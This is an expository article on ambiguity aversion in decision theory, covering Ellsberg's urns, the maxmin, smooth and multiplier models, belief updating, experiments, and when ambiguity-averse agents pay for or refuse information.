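# Ambiguity aversion and the drive to gather information and control the environment

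## Unknown probabilities and the dislike of them

In decision theory, ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones when the average prospects are the same. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, since the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known. Someone betting on an election in an unfamiliar country also faces ambiguity, because the odds themselves are uncertain. Many people dislike the election bet more, even when they have no reason to think their chances are worse. Economists have mostly treated this dislike as a puzzle about choice, but it also gives people a reason to gather information or control their environment.

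### Ellsberg's two urns

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player picks an urn and a colour, draws one ball, and wins 100 dollars if the colour matches. People typically don't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they prefer urn A to urn B whether the bet is on red or black.

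No single probability fits both choices. Suppose the player thinks that a ball from urn B is red with probability p. Preferring urn A for red means that p is below one half, but preferring urn A for black means that 1 − p is below one half, so p is above one half. These choices conflict with Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility, in which a rational person acts as if every event had a probability and picks the option with the highest average utility. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, still thought the behaviour deliberate and orderly. In his account, people shift their best estimates towards the worst case without actually expecting it.

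*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports how the leading theorists of the day responded to Ellsberg's urn problems. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed Savage's axioms, but Savage himself broke them. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa tended to break them and then feel guilty.

Raiffa supplied the standard objection. Applied to the two urns, it says that someone who prefers urn A for each colour should also prefer a coin flip between the two urn A bets to a coin flip between the two urn B bets. Yet both coin flips give an even chance of 100 dollars, whatever urn B contains, so there seems to be nothing for the player to avoid. One reply, which Machina and Siniscalchi credit to Kenneth Brewer, is that the objection works only if the player can choose which side to bet on. A patient can't flip a coin to decide whether to gain from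 a drug's success or from its failure. Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, go further and argue that it would be irrational to treat poor information as though it were good.

### Three models

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known model, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The agent holds a set C of probability distributions that it considers possible, and ranks each option f by its lowest expected utility over that set:

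$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)]$$

Here u is the utility of an outcome and E_p is the average under distribution p. Suppose the agent knows that between 38 and 62 of the 100 balls in urn B are red, so the chance of red lies between 0.38 and 0.62. A bet pays 10 if the ball is red. Let utility equal money, which rules out any aversion to risk. The expected payoff is between 3.8 and 6.2, and the maxmin agent values the bet at 3.8. The same bet on urn A is worth 5. A bet on black from urn B is also worth 3.8, because the worst case is now 62 red balls. The agent uses a different probability of red for each bet, which is how it avoids Ellsberg's contradiction.

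People sometimes call it paranoid to judge a bet by the worst probability in a set. Epstein and Schneider answer that the set need not contain every logically possible probability. For example, an agent who knows nothing about an urn may still consider only probabilities from one third to two thirds. That seems right, but the agent's choices then depend heavily on where the range comes from.

The smooth ambiguity model, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, doesn't jump to the worst case. The agent puts a weight μ on each distribution it considers possible, computes the expected utility under each, and passes the results through an increasing function φ before averaging:

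$$V(f) = E_\mu\big[\varphi\big(E_p[u(f)]\big)\big]$$

If φ is a straight line, the agent simply maximizes expected utility. If φ is concave (it flattens as it rises), good surprises about the odds count for less than bad ones, so spread between the distributions lowers the value.

If the probabilities 0.38 and 0.62 each get half the weight, and φ takes the exponential form that Klibanoff and colleagues derive for constant ambiguity aversion, φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), then the bet on red is worth 4.66 in money when α is 0.5, 4.41 when α is 1 and 3.87 when α is 10. The value approaches 3.8, the maxmin answer, as α grows without limit, and 5 as α shrinks to zero.

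Klibanoff and colleagues see the smooth model's main advantage as its separation of μ, what the agent believes, from φ, how much it dislikes ambiguity. In the maxmin model, a wider set of priors might mean worse information or a stronger dislike of bad information, and the formula does not distinguish them. Epstein and Schneider doubt that the smooth model's separation is real. They point to cases where its assumptions imply that an agent pays more for a bet on the urn it knows less about.

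Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took their version from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Their agent has a best guess p* but fears that it is mistaken. In the resulting multiplier preferences every alternative p counts, at a penalty for its distance from the best guess:

$$V(f) = \min_{p} \big\{ E_p[u(f)] + \theta R(p \,\|\, p^*) \big\}$$

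R is relative entropy, the average under p of the logarithm of p/p*. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. A small θ puts little penalty on distributions far from p*, so the agent worries more about them. An infinite θ means complete trust in p*. With a best guess of 0.5 and θ at about 20.4, the minimizing probability of red in the example is again 0.38, but the penalty raises the value to 4.39.

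For bets on events without stated odds, which include nearly everything in financial markets, an agent with multiplier preferences makes the same choices as a more risk-averse expected utility maximizer. The model also can't explain some choices between two ambiguous urns. If the agent is told that one urn contains at least 40 balls of each colour and is told nothing about the other, the model doesn't allow the agent to prefer the first urn both when betting on one colour and when betting on the other.

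### Updating a set of probabilities

An agent with one prior distribution learns by Bayes' rule, and an agent with a set of priors can apply the rule to each prior separately and keep the resulting set. Theorists call this prior-by-prior updating or full Bayesian updating.

New information can turn a precise probability into a range, as Ellsberg's other urn shows. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. If the prior probability of black was b, the new probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + b). That equals 1 if b was zero and one third if b was two thirds, so the probability of red now ranges from one third to 1. In some problems the range widens whatever the agent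 learns, an effect known as dilation.

Machina and Siniscalchi use this urn to show how a maxmin agent can abandon its own plan. The agent wins 100 dollars if the ball is yellow; if it isn't, the agent chooses between betting on red and betting on black. Beforehand, the plan to choose black looks best, because it wins on black or yellow, which together have a known two-thirds chance. The plan to choose red has a worst case of one third. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the worst case is zero for black and one third for red, so it switches to red. An agent that foresees this switch will accept an even chance of 100 dollars at the start instead, even though the plan to choose black has a better chance of winning, because it can't trust itself to carry out that plan.

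An alternative, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability. Here, the only prior left is that the urn has no yellow balls, so the probability of black is two thirds and the agent sticks to its plan. This is not a general solution, because other updating rules run into the same trouble in other decision problems.

An agent who updates prior by prior can also learn nothing. If each prior for the urn with 38 to 62 red balls is a firm opinion about the exact number, draws with replacement leave the range of probabilities unchanged, because someone certain that there are 38 red balls expects red with probability 0.38 however many draws they see. To learn, the agent needs priors that each spread some weight over several possible compositions. Under maximum-likelihood updating, an agent with the same firm opinions about the exact number infers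 too much, discarding every prior except the one that gives red a probability of 0.62 after a single red draw.

### How common it is, and when it reverses

Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 39 Ellsberg-type experiments and found that, on average, slightly more than half of subjects were ambiguity-averse, though individual studies ranged from 8% to 93%. Part of that spread comes from differences in method. Machina and Siniscalchi review several studies that found much less aversion when subjects priced each bet separately than when they compared the bets directly.

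Ambiguity aversion also depends on the odds and on whether people stand to gain or lose. Ellsberg suspected as much from an urn with ten colours. If the known chance of winning is only 10%, an unknown chance might be much better, and hope can outweigh fear. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) used bets on stock indices and found a fourfold pattern, in which people avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses but sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses.

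Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, expected the same pattern but found only part of it. More than 500 participants chose between a bag with a known mix of coloured chips and a bag with an unknown mix. Each participant picked a winning colour before hearing any details, so nobody could suspect a rigged bag. Some stood to gain 20 euros and others to lose 20, at either even odds or one in ten, and further groups faced a gain or loss of 10. Participants were averse to the unknown bag when they stood to gain at even odds. With losses or long odds, they were neutral or preferred the unknown bag. The two studies' results therefore conflict on unlikely losses, which are the concern of insurance and most thinking about disasters. Surveys of professional actuaries and underwriters do find ambiguity aversion for such losses.

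It is also unclear how much of the urn behaviour comes from a dislike of unknown odds. In the usual experiment, someone else knows what is in the urn, and it is sensible to avoid betting against better-informed people. When Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed this difference in information but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, raise a different doubt. Their known urn offered a 49% chance of winning by betting on white. The unknown urn held green and yellow balls, and before seeing two sample draws from it, subjects chose how they would bet after each possible result. Many chose white if the samples were one green and one yellow. Betting on whichever colour came first would have given them a 50% chance, because the two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains.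 No standard model of ambiguity aversion allows the inferior choice, yet 18 of the 27 subjects made this mistake or a similar one. The sample is tiny, but the share is close to what ordinary Ellsberg experiments find. Some people in those experiments may therefore be following a rule of thumb ("take the odds you know") rather than weighing up a set of probabilities.

### Related attitudes

Ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion, though the two are easily confused. A risk-averse person prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 10, even though the probabilities are known. The maxmin agent valuing the bet on red was indifferent between those two, yet valued the bet on urn B at 3.8 instead of 5. In that model, the curve of u represents the attitude to risk and the set C represents the attitude to ambiguity, so either can change without the other. People's attitudes to risk and ambiguity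 can also differ. Kocher and colleagues found no significant correlation between them, and Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025) found subjects who were risk-averse but liked ambiguity when the size of the prize was unknown.

Psychologists also study intolerance of uncertainty, the personality trait of being distressed by not knowing what will happen. People can feel this distress even when they know the odds.

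### Learn, avoid or control

Someone who dislikes urn B can learn more about its contents by drawing sample balls or questioning whoever filled it. They can also avoid the urn by betting on urn A or not betting, or take control by emptying urn B and refilling it.

Learning may not remove all ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider describe a series of urns that all contain one ball of the same unknown colour, plus either two or six others, half black and half white. The number of other balls varies from urn to urn in no known way. Enough draws will reveal the colour of the shared ball. If it is black, the chance of drawing black from the next urn is still either 4/7 or 2/3, and past draws can't show which.

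Financial models mostly predict that ambiguity-averse investors will avoid ambiguity by taking more cautious positions. In the maxmin model, they may stay out of a market altogether. Suppose an asset's expected return lies somewhere between −1% and +3%. The worst-case expected return is −1% from buying it and −3% from betting against it, so a maxmin investor does neither. An investor with smooth preferences and a central estimate of +1% would buy at least a little.

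Kocher and colleagues cite theoretical work in which ambiguity aversion changes how much people should spend on self-protection, that is, on making a loss less likely. In the urn example, the maxmin agent would pay up to 1.2 either to have urn B refilled with 50 balls of each colour or to move its bet to urn A. But an agent that controls the urn's contents would do better to put in 100 red balls and win for certain. That control is worth 6.2 to the maxmin agent and 5 to an agent with no dislike of ambiguity, so ambiguity aversion explains 1.2 of the 6.2.

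## What an ambiguity-averse agent will pay to know

An agent that dislikes unknown odds can try to learn them. The value of information is the most the agent would pay to receive it before deciding. An expected utility maximizer would pay only for information that might change its decision. Ambiguity aversion can add a second reason to pay, since knowing the odds removes something the agent dislikes. Whether ambiguity aversion raises the amount the agent would pay depends on its other options and on whether it knows how likely each possible piece of news is.

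### The price of an urn's contents

Suppose the chance of drawing red from an urn is either 0.2 or 0.8, and a correct bet on either colour pays 10. The agent thinks the probability that the urn is mostly red could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Utility again equals money.

An agent that learns the composition bets on the more common colour and wins with probability 0.8, so its expected payoff is 8 whatever the composition or its attitude to ambiguity. Without that knowledge, the chance of red is 0.2 + 0.6w, where w is the weight on the mostly red composition, and lies between 0.38 and 0.62. The maxmin agent values a bet on either colour at 3.8 and would pay up to 4.2 to learn the composition. A Bayesian who gives the two compositions equal weight values the bet at 5 and would pay up to 3.0. The information is worth 3.0 for picking the right colour, and the extra 1.2 the maxmin agent would pay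 comes from ambiguity aversion.

Agents with smooth preferences would pay more than the Bayesian but less than the maxmin agent. If weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely and φ has the exponential form used earlier, they would pay 3.34 when α is 0.5, 3.59 when α is 1 and 4.13 when α is 10. More ambiguity also raises the amount an ambiguity-averse agent would pay. If w could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the maxmin agent would pay 5.4, while the Bayesian would still pay 3.0.

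The extra 1.2 disappears if the agent can pick its colour by tossing a coin. It then wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so even the maxmin agent values the uninformed bet at 5 and will pay at most 3.0 for the information. This is Raiffa's objection again, and it too works only if the agent can choose which side to bet on. The coin also doesn't help an agent that imagines the toss coming first and then worries about whichever bet it selects.

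### How the price depends on aversion

In *Ambiguity and the value of information*, Snow (2010) used a variant of the smooth model to prove the general result that information that resolves ambiguity becomes more valuable as ambiguity or the agent's aversion to it increases. An increase in ambiguity here means a mean-preserving spread, in which the possible probabilities move further apart while their average stays the same. Agents that like ambiguity would pay to avoid information that reduces it.

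Quiggin (2007), in *Ambiguity and the value of information*, showed that the value of information can be used to define ambiguity aversion. The argument uses bets whose odds are nearly the same under any reasonable belief, such as a bet on whether a distant decimal digit of tomorrow's temperature is even. In the limit, an expected utility maximizer would pay nothing for information about such bets.

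*The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) gives a formula that would let an experimenter work out someone's ambiguity aversion from how much they offer to pay to learn the composition of an urn. The urn holds green and blue balls, and the person has to bet on a given colour. They can buy the information first, but they can't change the bet or withdraw from it, so an expected utility maximizer would pay nothing.

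Attanasi and Montesano use Choquet expected utility, a model in which the agent gives each colour a decision weight v in place of a probability. The two weights can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall, 1 − v(g) − v(b), is the index of ambiguity aversion. Let the prizes be H for a win and L for a loss, and let V be the highest price the agent would pay. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent at that price between betting on green uninformed and betting on green informed:

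$$L + (H-L)\,v(g) = L + (H-L)\Pr(g) - V$$

Hence v(g) = Pr(g) − V/(H − L). The same equation holds for blue, and since the agent knows no more about one colour than the other, V should be the same for both. Adding the two equations, with Pr(g) + Pr(b) = 1, gives

$$1 - v(g) - v(b) = \frac{2V}{H-L}$$

The maxmin agent in effect gives each colour a weight of 0.38, so its index is 0.24. With prizes of 10 and 0, it would pay 1.2, the same as the extra amount in the urn example. The most ambiguity-averse agent possible gives both colours zero weight and would pay 5, half the gap between the prizes.

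Risk aversion lowers the price an agent will pay to learn the composition. The payment is a certain loss, and the bet is just as risky afterwards, only with known odds. A risk-averse agent particularly minds having paid if it then loses the bet. For example, suppose an agent with exponential utility values a fair coin toss for 10 at only 2.83. With the same ambiguity index of 0.24, it would pay 0.84 for the composition, compared with 1.2 for a risk-neutral agent. An equally risk-averse agent that likes ambiguity, with an index of −0.24, would demand 1.01 to learn the composition. An experimenter therefore needs to measure risk aversion too before inferring anything from the price.

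In a second version of the problem, the agent can withdraw after learning the urn's composition, without paying the fee to play. Suppose the fee is 5, the urn is large and every composition is equally likely. Withdrawing whenever the chance of winning is below one half saves 1.25 on average, so the most the risk-neutral agent will pay to learn the composition rises from 1.2 to 2.45. The right to withdraw is worth more when the fee is higher.

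### When the news itself is ambiguous

One step in this derivation is questionable. Attanasi and Montesano put the true probability of green into the agent's valuation before the agent has learned it. Because the price and the decision weight are the same for both colours, that probability has to be one half. The agent in effect expects the news to average out at even odds, although it does not treat the urn that way without the news. The assumption is explicit in the version with withdrawal, where the urn comes from a collection containing equal numbers of every composition. But then the agent knows the odds at both stages, so the bet is a two-stage lottery. Some people dislike such lotteries, though experimental results differ on how closely this dislike is connected to ambiguity aversion.

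Suppose the agent has to bet on red from the urn with a 0.2 or 0.8 chance of red. The bet is worth 8 after good news and 2 after bad news. A maxmin agent that is as unsure about the news as about the urn gives good news a weight of 0.3, so it values hearing the news and then betting at 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8. The uninformed bet is also worth 3.8, so the agent would pay nothing for the news. It would pay 1.2 if it thought good and bad news were equally likely.

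Snow avoids the problem by considering information that leaves the agent's average expectations unchanged. Couture, Lemarié and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of information that reduces ambiguity on the use of pesticides*, make a similar assumption, under which resolving ambiguity replaces a range of probabilities with its midpoint. They also model a warning system that tells farmers whether the chance of a pest attack lies in the upper or lower half of the range. This system is worth at least as much as halving the range around its midpoint, because the farmer can respond differently to each warning. However, the model assumes that the two warnings have known, equal odds.

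If the news is ambiguous, an ambiguity-averse agent with a safe alternative may pay less for it than a Bayesian would. Suppose the agent can bet on red or take a sure 4.5. The uninformed Bayesian bets and expects 5. Once informed, it would bet only if the urn were mostly red, which raises its expectation to 6.25, so it will pay up to 1.25 for the information. The uninformed maxmin agent takes the 4.5. Information raises its worst-case expectation to 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 5.55, so it will pay only 1.05. It already avoids the ambiguity by taking the sure payment, and the news might only confirm that choice. The maxmin agent pays more than the Bayesian if the sure payment is between 2 and 4.25, and less if it is between 4.25 and 8. Ambiguity aversion is therefore most likely to increase the demand for information when the agent has no good way to avoid the unknown odds.

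### Better and worse sources of information

Most real information is partial, and in the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell found a way to rank sources of it. He used "experiment" to mean any process that produces signals with a known probability in each state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. *Blackwell’s Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (Li and Zhou, 2015) gives the example of news sent by email, which gets lost one time in 100, or by telegraph, which gets lost one time in ten. Someone who threw away at random one in 11 of the emails that arrived would be exactly as well informed as someone with a telegraph, so email is more informative.

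By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is more informative than another if and only if every expected utility maximizer values it at least as highly in every decision problem. Boğaçhan Çelen extended this to maxmin agents in 2012, and Li and Zhou later extended it to a much wider class of ambiguity-averse preferences, including the smooth and multiplier models. Li and Zhou assume that the agent can commit in advance to how it will respond to each signal, and that only the state of the world is ambiguous, so the agent knows how likely each signal is in each state.

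One half of the proof is simple and doesn't rely on ambiguity aversion. An agent with the more informative experiment can add the noise itself and carry out any plan that the other experiment allows, so it can't do worse. The other half shows that if the first experiment is not more informative than the second, the second is worth more for some payoffs. This can fail for agents that like ambiguity. For example, an extreme optimist who considers every probability possible and judges each plan by its best case already expects the best payoff, so all experiments are worth the same to it.

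In the urn example, drawing one ball and putting it back is less informative than learning the composition. Suppose the agent plans to bet on whichever colour it draws. It wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 under either composition, so the plan is worth 6.8. A maxmin agent that can't toss a coin would pay 3.0 for the draw and 4.2 for the full composition. The Bayesian would pay 1.8 and 3.0. Both value the full composition more than the draw, as the theorem implies. But the theorem doesn't imply that the ambiguity-averse agent will pay more than the Bayesian, so it can't by itself show that ambiguity aversion raises the demand for information. Nor does it rank two experiments when neither is a noisy version of the other. *Blackwell without Priors (2025)* proposes a finer ranking that covers some of those cases and agrees with Blackwell's wherever Blackwell's applies.

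How much the agent will pay for information depends heavily on whether it commits to a plan before seeing the signal. Heyen and Wiesenfarth (2014), in *Informativeness of Experiments for MEU*, object that Çelen's agent considers the worst case only once, for the plan as a whole. An agent that decides after seeing the signal considers the worst case afresh each time. In the urn example, the worst-case chance of red after a red draw is about 0.58, as is the worst-case chance of black after a black draw. An agent that foresees this reassessment values betting after a draw at only 5.79, so it would pay 1.99 for the draw instead of 3.0.

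Heyen and Wiesenfarth give an example in which a signal loses all its value if the agent cannot commit to a plan. One action yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while the other yields −1 and 2. The chance of the first state is somewhere between one quarter and three quarters. With a signal that is right 70% of the time, the best committed plan has an expected payoff of 0.7 in either state. But an agent that cannot commit to a plan prefers to hedge after seeing either signal, taking the first action with probability three quarters. Its expected payoff is then 0.5, the same as with no signal. In other problems, such an agent will refuse even free information.

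### Traders who can't interpret a price

In financial markets, traders can learn for free by watching prices. In a standard model by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, this limits how much information they buy. As more traders pay for research, the price reveals more, so the others gain less from paying. *Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Price Swings in Asset Markets* (Mele and Sangiorgi, 2015) shows that ambiguity aversion can reverse this effect.

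In the model, an asset's payoff has one part that traders can learn at a cost and another that nobody can learn. Uninformed traders don't know the average of the learnable part, only a range for it. Random changes in supply also affect the price, so an uninformed trader who sees a low price has to judge whether informed traders have had bad news or supply was large. Bayes' rule would give a single answer if the trader knew the average, but with only a range it gives many, and the maxmin trader plans for the worst one.

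If nobody else is informed, the price contains no news to interpret. A trader who bought information would gain an advantage only if the true average differed from the one built into the price. The size of that difference is ambiguous, so an ambiguity-averse trader gives it little weight, much like the agent that has to bet on red. But if everyone else is informed, the price contains news that the uninformed trader can't interpret. Mele and Sangiorgi compare this to Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, where ruling out either black or yellow turns the known odds of red into a range. Only a person who knows the mix of black and yellow can work out the new odds.

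When ambiguity is high enough, this effect outweighs the benefit of learning from others for free, and each trader who buys information gives the rest more reason to buy it. The market can then settle with either few or many informed traders, and a small change in ambiguity can cause a large swing in prices. In a version with smooth preferences, traders' uncertainty about the average has this effect only if they are averse to ambiguity. The main conclusions also hold when traders commit to their portfolios in advance.

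### What people pay in experiments

Few experiments have directly measured what people will pay for such information. In an early one, Berg and Eisenberger (1996, *An experiment on the evaluation of information under risk and ambiguity*) asked 157 students what they would pay to learn the outcomes of lotteries with varying degrees of ambiguity. The answers didn't show the pessimism that Choquet expected utility predicts. But learning the outcome removes risk as well as ambiguity, so the experiment didn't test what people would pay to learn only the odds.

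Couture and colleagues asked 25 farmers and 59 agricultural students whether they would pay for pesticide at each of 14 costs. In some cases the participants knew the chance of a pest attack, and in others they knew only a range. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's attitudes, then calculated what information should be worth to that person. Replacing a range of 10% to 50% with a known 30% was worth about 11 euros per hectare to participants who were averse or neutral to ambiguity, and about −15 euros to those who liked it. Narrowing the range to 20% to 40% was worth about 4 euros to the first group and −7 euros to the second. In the published version, *The value of information under ambiguity* (2024), the averages across all participants run from 0.9 to 3.3 euros, depending on the information. The signs match the theory, but the model used to calculate the values largely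 determines their signs, and no participant bought information.

In *Risk and ambiguity in a public good game* (Van Driessche, Boun My and Brunette, 2024), participants bid for information about the chance of a disaster. Groups of four faced a possible climate disaster for ten rounds. Each member divided 25 tokens between making the disaster less likely for everyone and reducing their own loss if it happened. The starting chance of disaster was 70%, 83% or 97%, and in one treatment the 64 participants could bid up to 50 units of experimental money to learn which. They bid more than zero 53% of the time, and the average bid, including zeros, was 10.7 units.

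Ambiguity-averse participants bid 12.4 on average and ambiguity-neutral ones bid 5.6, as theory predicts. But those who liked ambiguity bid the most, at 14.8, though theory suggests they should have valued the information least. There were only about 11 of them, so this may be chance. The information was also useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing the disaster. Participants who learned the starting chance was 70% spent about 20 tokens, against fewer than 15 for those who learned it was 97%. The bids therefore reflect both the practical value of the information and any dislike of ambiguity, and the experiment can't separate the two.

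Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, proposed a cleaner test. Participants would bet on bags of 100 red and blue balls, with and without sample draws. One bag's composition would be picked with known odds, and another's would be ambiguous. Before seeing a sample, participants would commit to a bet for each possible result, as Li and Zhou's theorem requires. Bricet also reviews an earlier experiment by Trautmann and Zeckhauser, in which people passed up chances to learn about an ambiguous urn, even its exact contents, and chose an urn with known odds instead.

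## When an ambiguity-averse agent refuses free information

An expected utility maximizer has no reason to refuse free information, because it can ignore whatever it can't use. But some information turns known odds into unknown ones, and an ambiguity-averse agent, which dislikes unknown odds, may refuse such information or even pay to avoid it.

### Why free information can't hurt a Bayesian

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent with a single prior who updates by Bayes' rule. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain the proof with two urns. Urn X holds 8 black marbles and 2 white, and urn Y holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin toss determines the urn, and the agent can bet that a marble drawn from it will be black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong.

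An agent that doesn't know which urn the coin flip selected will bet, because the bet is worth 1 on average. If the agent learns the urn first, the bet is worth 2.2 for urn X and −0.2 for urn Y, so it will bet only if the urn is X, for an average of 1.1.

The uninformed agent has to choose one action for every case, but the informed agent can choose the best action in each. Let a be an action and let E_k be the possible pieces of news. Then

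$$\sum_k p(E_k)\max_a E_p[u(a)\mid E_k] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k p(E_k)\,E_p[u(a)\mid E_k] \;=\; \max_a E_p[u(a)]$$

The left side is the informed agent's expected value, and the right side is the uninformed agent's. "Free" means that learning doesn't change the value of any outcome, so the theorem doesn't cover cases like learning the end of a novel before reading it. The information can still be bad news. An agent that expected 1.1 expects 0 after learning that the coin picked urn Y.

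The equality on the right is the step that fails for a set of priors. With one prior, an action's value before the news is the average of its possible values afterwards. A maxmin agent judges the action by one worst case before the news and by a new worst case after each piece of news, and these may come from different distributions. For such an agent,

$$\min_p E_p[u(a)] \;\ge\; \min_p \sum_k p(E_k)\,\min_q E_q[u(a)\mid E_k]$$

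An action can therefore look good beforehand and bad after every possible piece of news. The agent still gains from adapting its action to the news, but it may lose more than it gains.

### Dilation

Now suppose the agent knows only that each urn holds 10 marbles and that 10 of the 20 are black. The chance of drawing black is still one half, since any black marble missing from urn X must be in urn Y, and the bet is still worth 1. But once the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is a certain loss of 1, so a maxmin agent declines the bet and gets 0. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn the coin picked.

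This is dilation, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993. It also happens with a fair coin tossed twice, if the agent doesn't know whether or how the second toss depends on the first. The chance of heads on the second toss is one half until the agent sees the first toss, and then it could be anything from zero to one.

The maxmin agent's fears contradict each other. If the coin picks urn X, the agent worries that X has no black marbles, and if the coin picks urn Y, it worries that Y has none. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) describes the problem as a game against a bookmaker who chooses the probabilities. If the bookmaker must choose before the agent observes anything, the agent's safest strategy is sometimes to ignore what it observes. Updating each prior separately makes more sense against a bookmaker who can choose after the observation.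 In the marble example, someone filled both urns before the coin toss, so the agent is protecting itself against a later choice that nobody can make.

### A bet that gets worse when the colour is known

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) looked for this behaviour in the laboratory in *A Test of Information Aversion*. Their urn held 21 balls: 5 green balls marked 1, 5 blue balls marked 2, and 11 others that were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4. Participants didn't know how many of the 11 were of each kind. A bet on "3 or 4" had a known 11/21 chance of winning, and a bet on "1 or 2" had a known 10/21 chance.

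If the agent learns that the ball is green, a bet on "1" wins with a chance between 5/16, if all 11 unknown balls are green, and 1, if none are. A bet on "3 or 4" wins with a chance between 0 and 11/16. So the best worst-case chance falls from 11/21 to 5/16. By symmetry, the same happens if the ball is blue. A Bayesian who thinks either colour equally likely for the unknown balls would still give "3 or 4" a chance of 11/21, and so would lose nothing by learning the colour.

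The experiment used two such urns. Participants first chose a bet on a ball of unknown colour, which paid 10 euros if they won and 4 if they lost. For the other urn, the experimenters drew a ball and announced its colour, and participants then chose between the same two bets with 50 cents added to both payoffs. Finally, they chose which of their two bets to keep. A maxmin agent that considers every division of the 11 balls possible values the uninformed bet at 7.14 euros and the informed one at 6.38, including the bonus. It would need a bonus of 1.27 euros to choose the informed bet. An agent that considers only 4 to 7 green balls possible would need 48 cents, so the 50-cent bonus would be barely enough.

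Of the 115 participants, 61.7% gave up the bonus and kept the uninformed bet. Based on two further choices modelled on Ellsberg's, 39 participants were classed as ambiguity-averse, and 76.9% of them gave up the bonus. So did 37 of the 68 participants classed as ambiguity-neutral. More than half of those who turned down the informed bet showed no ambiguity aversion elsewhere in the experiment, though two questions are a rough test and some of these people may have been mildly averse.

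The design also makes "refusing information" a loose description of what participants did. They had all heard the colour of the second ball before making the final choice, which was between a bet with known odds and a slightly better-paid bet with unknown odds. This is close to Ellsberg's original problem. Kops and Pasichnichenko chose this design because nobody can unlearn a colour, and two matching urns let the same person experience both situations. The result shows that people will accept a bet that pays slightly less to avoid the state of mind that the information produces. It is less clear that they would foresee this and ask not to hear the colour.

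In the published version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (2023), Kops and Pasichnichenko again find that information can have negative value and that its value is correlated with ambiguity aversion. They attribute the negative value to information that makes hedging impossible. In the urn, betting on "3 or 4" is a hedge because the combined number of green 3s and blue 4s is fixed. They also report that a wish to avoid complicated choices can't explain the result.

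The 2020 paper also suggests that ambiguity aversion may help explain echo chambers, in which people avoid evidence that would unsettle a firm opinion. The urn experiment can't test this, because no participant had an opinion about the urn to defend.

### Binding a later self, or disliking partial news

In Marciano Siniscalchi's 2011 theory of dynamic choice, an agent can avoid information as a way to bind its later self. The agent knows that news will change its preferences. It works out what it would do after each piece of news, then picks the best plan among those it would actually carry out, a method called consistent planning. In the marble example, it would gladly learn which urn the coin toss selected if it could commit to betting anyway, because that plan is worth 1. Without that commitment, it knows it would decline the bet after learning the urn, so it prefers not to find out.

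This motive would not make anyone give up Kops and Pasichnichenko's bonus if they had to choose before hearing the colour. Even the most pessimistic maxmin agent foresees that it will bet on "1 or 2" after either colour. Judged in advance, that plan has a known 10/21 chance of winning, only 1/21 less than the uninformed bet. That difference is worth 29 cents and the bonus is 50 cents, so a consistent planner would take the informed bet. Changes of mind were fairly common in the experiment, where 36% of participants chose different bets for the two urns. But those who gave up the bonus were not significantly more likely to have switched.

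Li (2015), in *Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity*, proposes that the agent may dislike partial news itself, even when the agent has no decision left to make. Li's example is an economics student who has sent job applications and now avoids the online forums where people post which universities are interviewing. The student may have some idea of the probability of finding a good job, and of the probability that demand for their specialty is weak, but no idea of the probability of finding a good job if demand is weak. Reading the forums would force the student to think about the last of these probabilities.

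Li's agent works backwards, valuing its bet after each possible piece of news and then combining these values. In Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, a bet that pays 100 dollars on black or yellow is worth 66.7. Suppose the agent will first learn whether the drawn ball is yellow but can't change its bet. If the ball is yellow, the bet is worth 100. If it isn't, there may be no black balls, so the bet is worth 0. The chance of hearing "yellow" may also be zero, so the maxmin agent values the whole bet at 0, as if the urn had neither black nor yellow balls.

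The example has the structure of Li's general result. Let F be an event that news will split into two parts, A and B. An agent is averse to partial information if and only if it always values bets on these events so that

$$U(F) \ge U(A) + U(B)$$

Li calls this property event complementarity. In the example, a bet on black or yellow is worth 66.7, while separate bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0.

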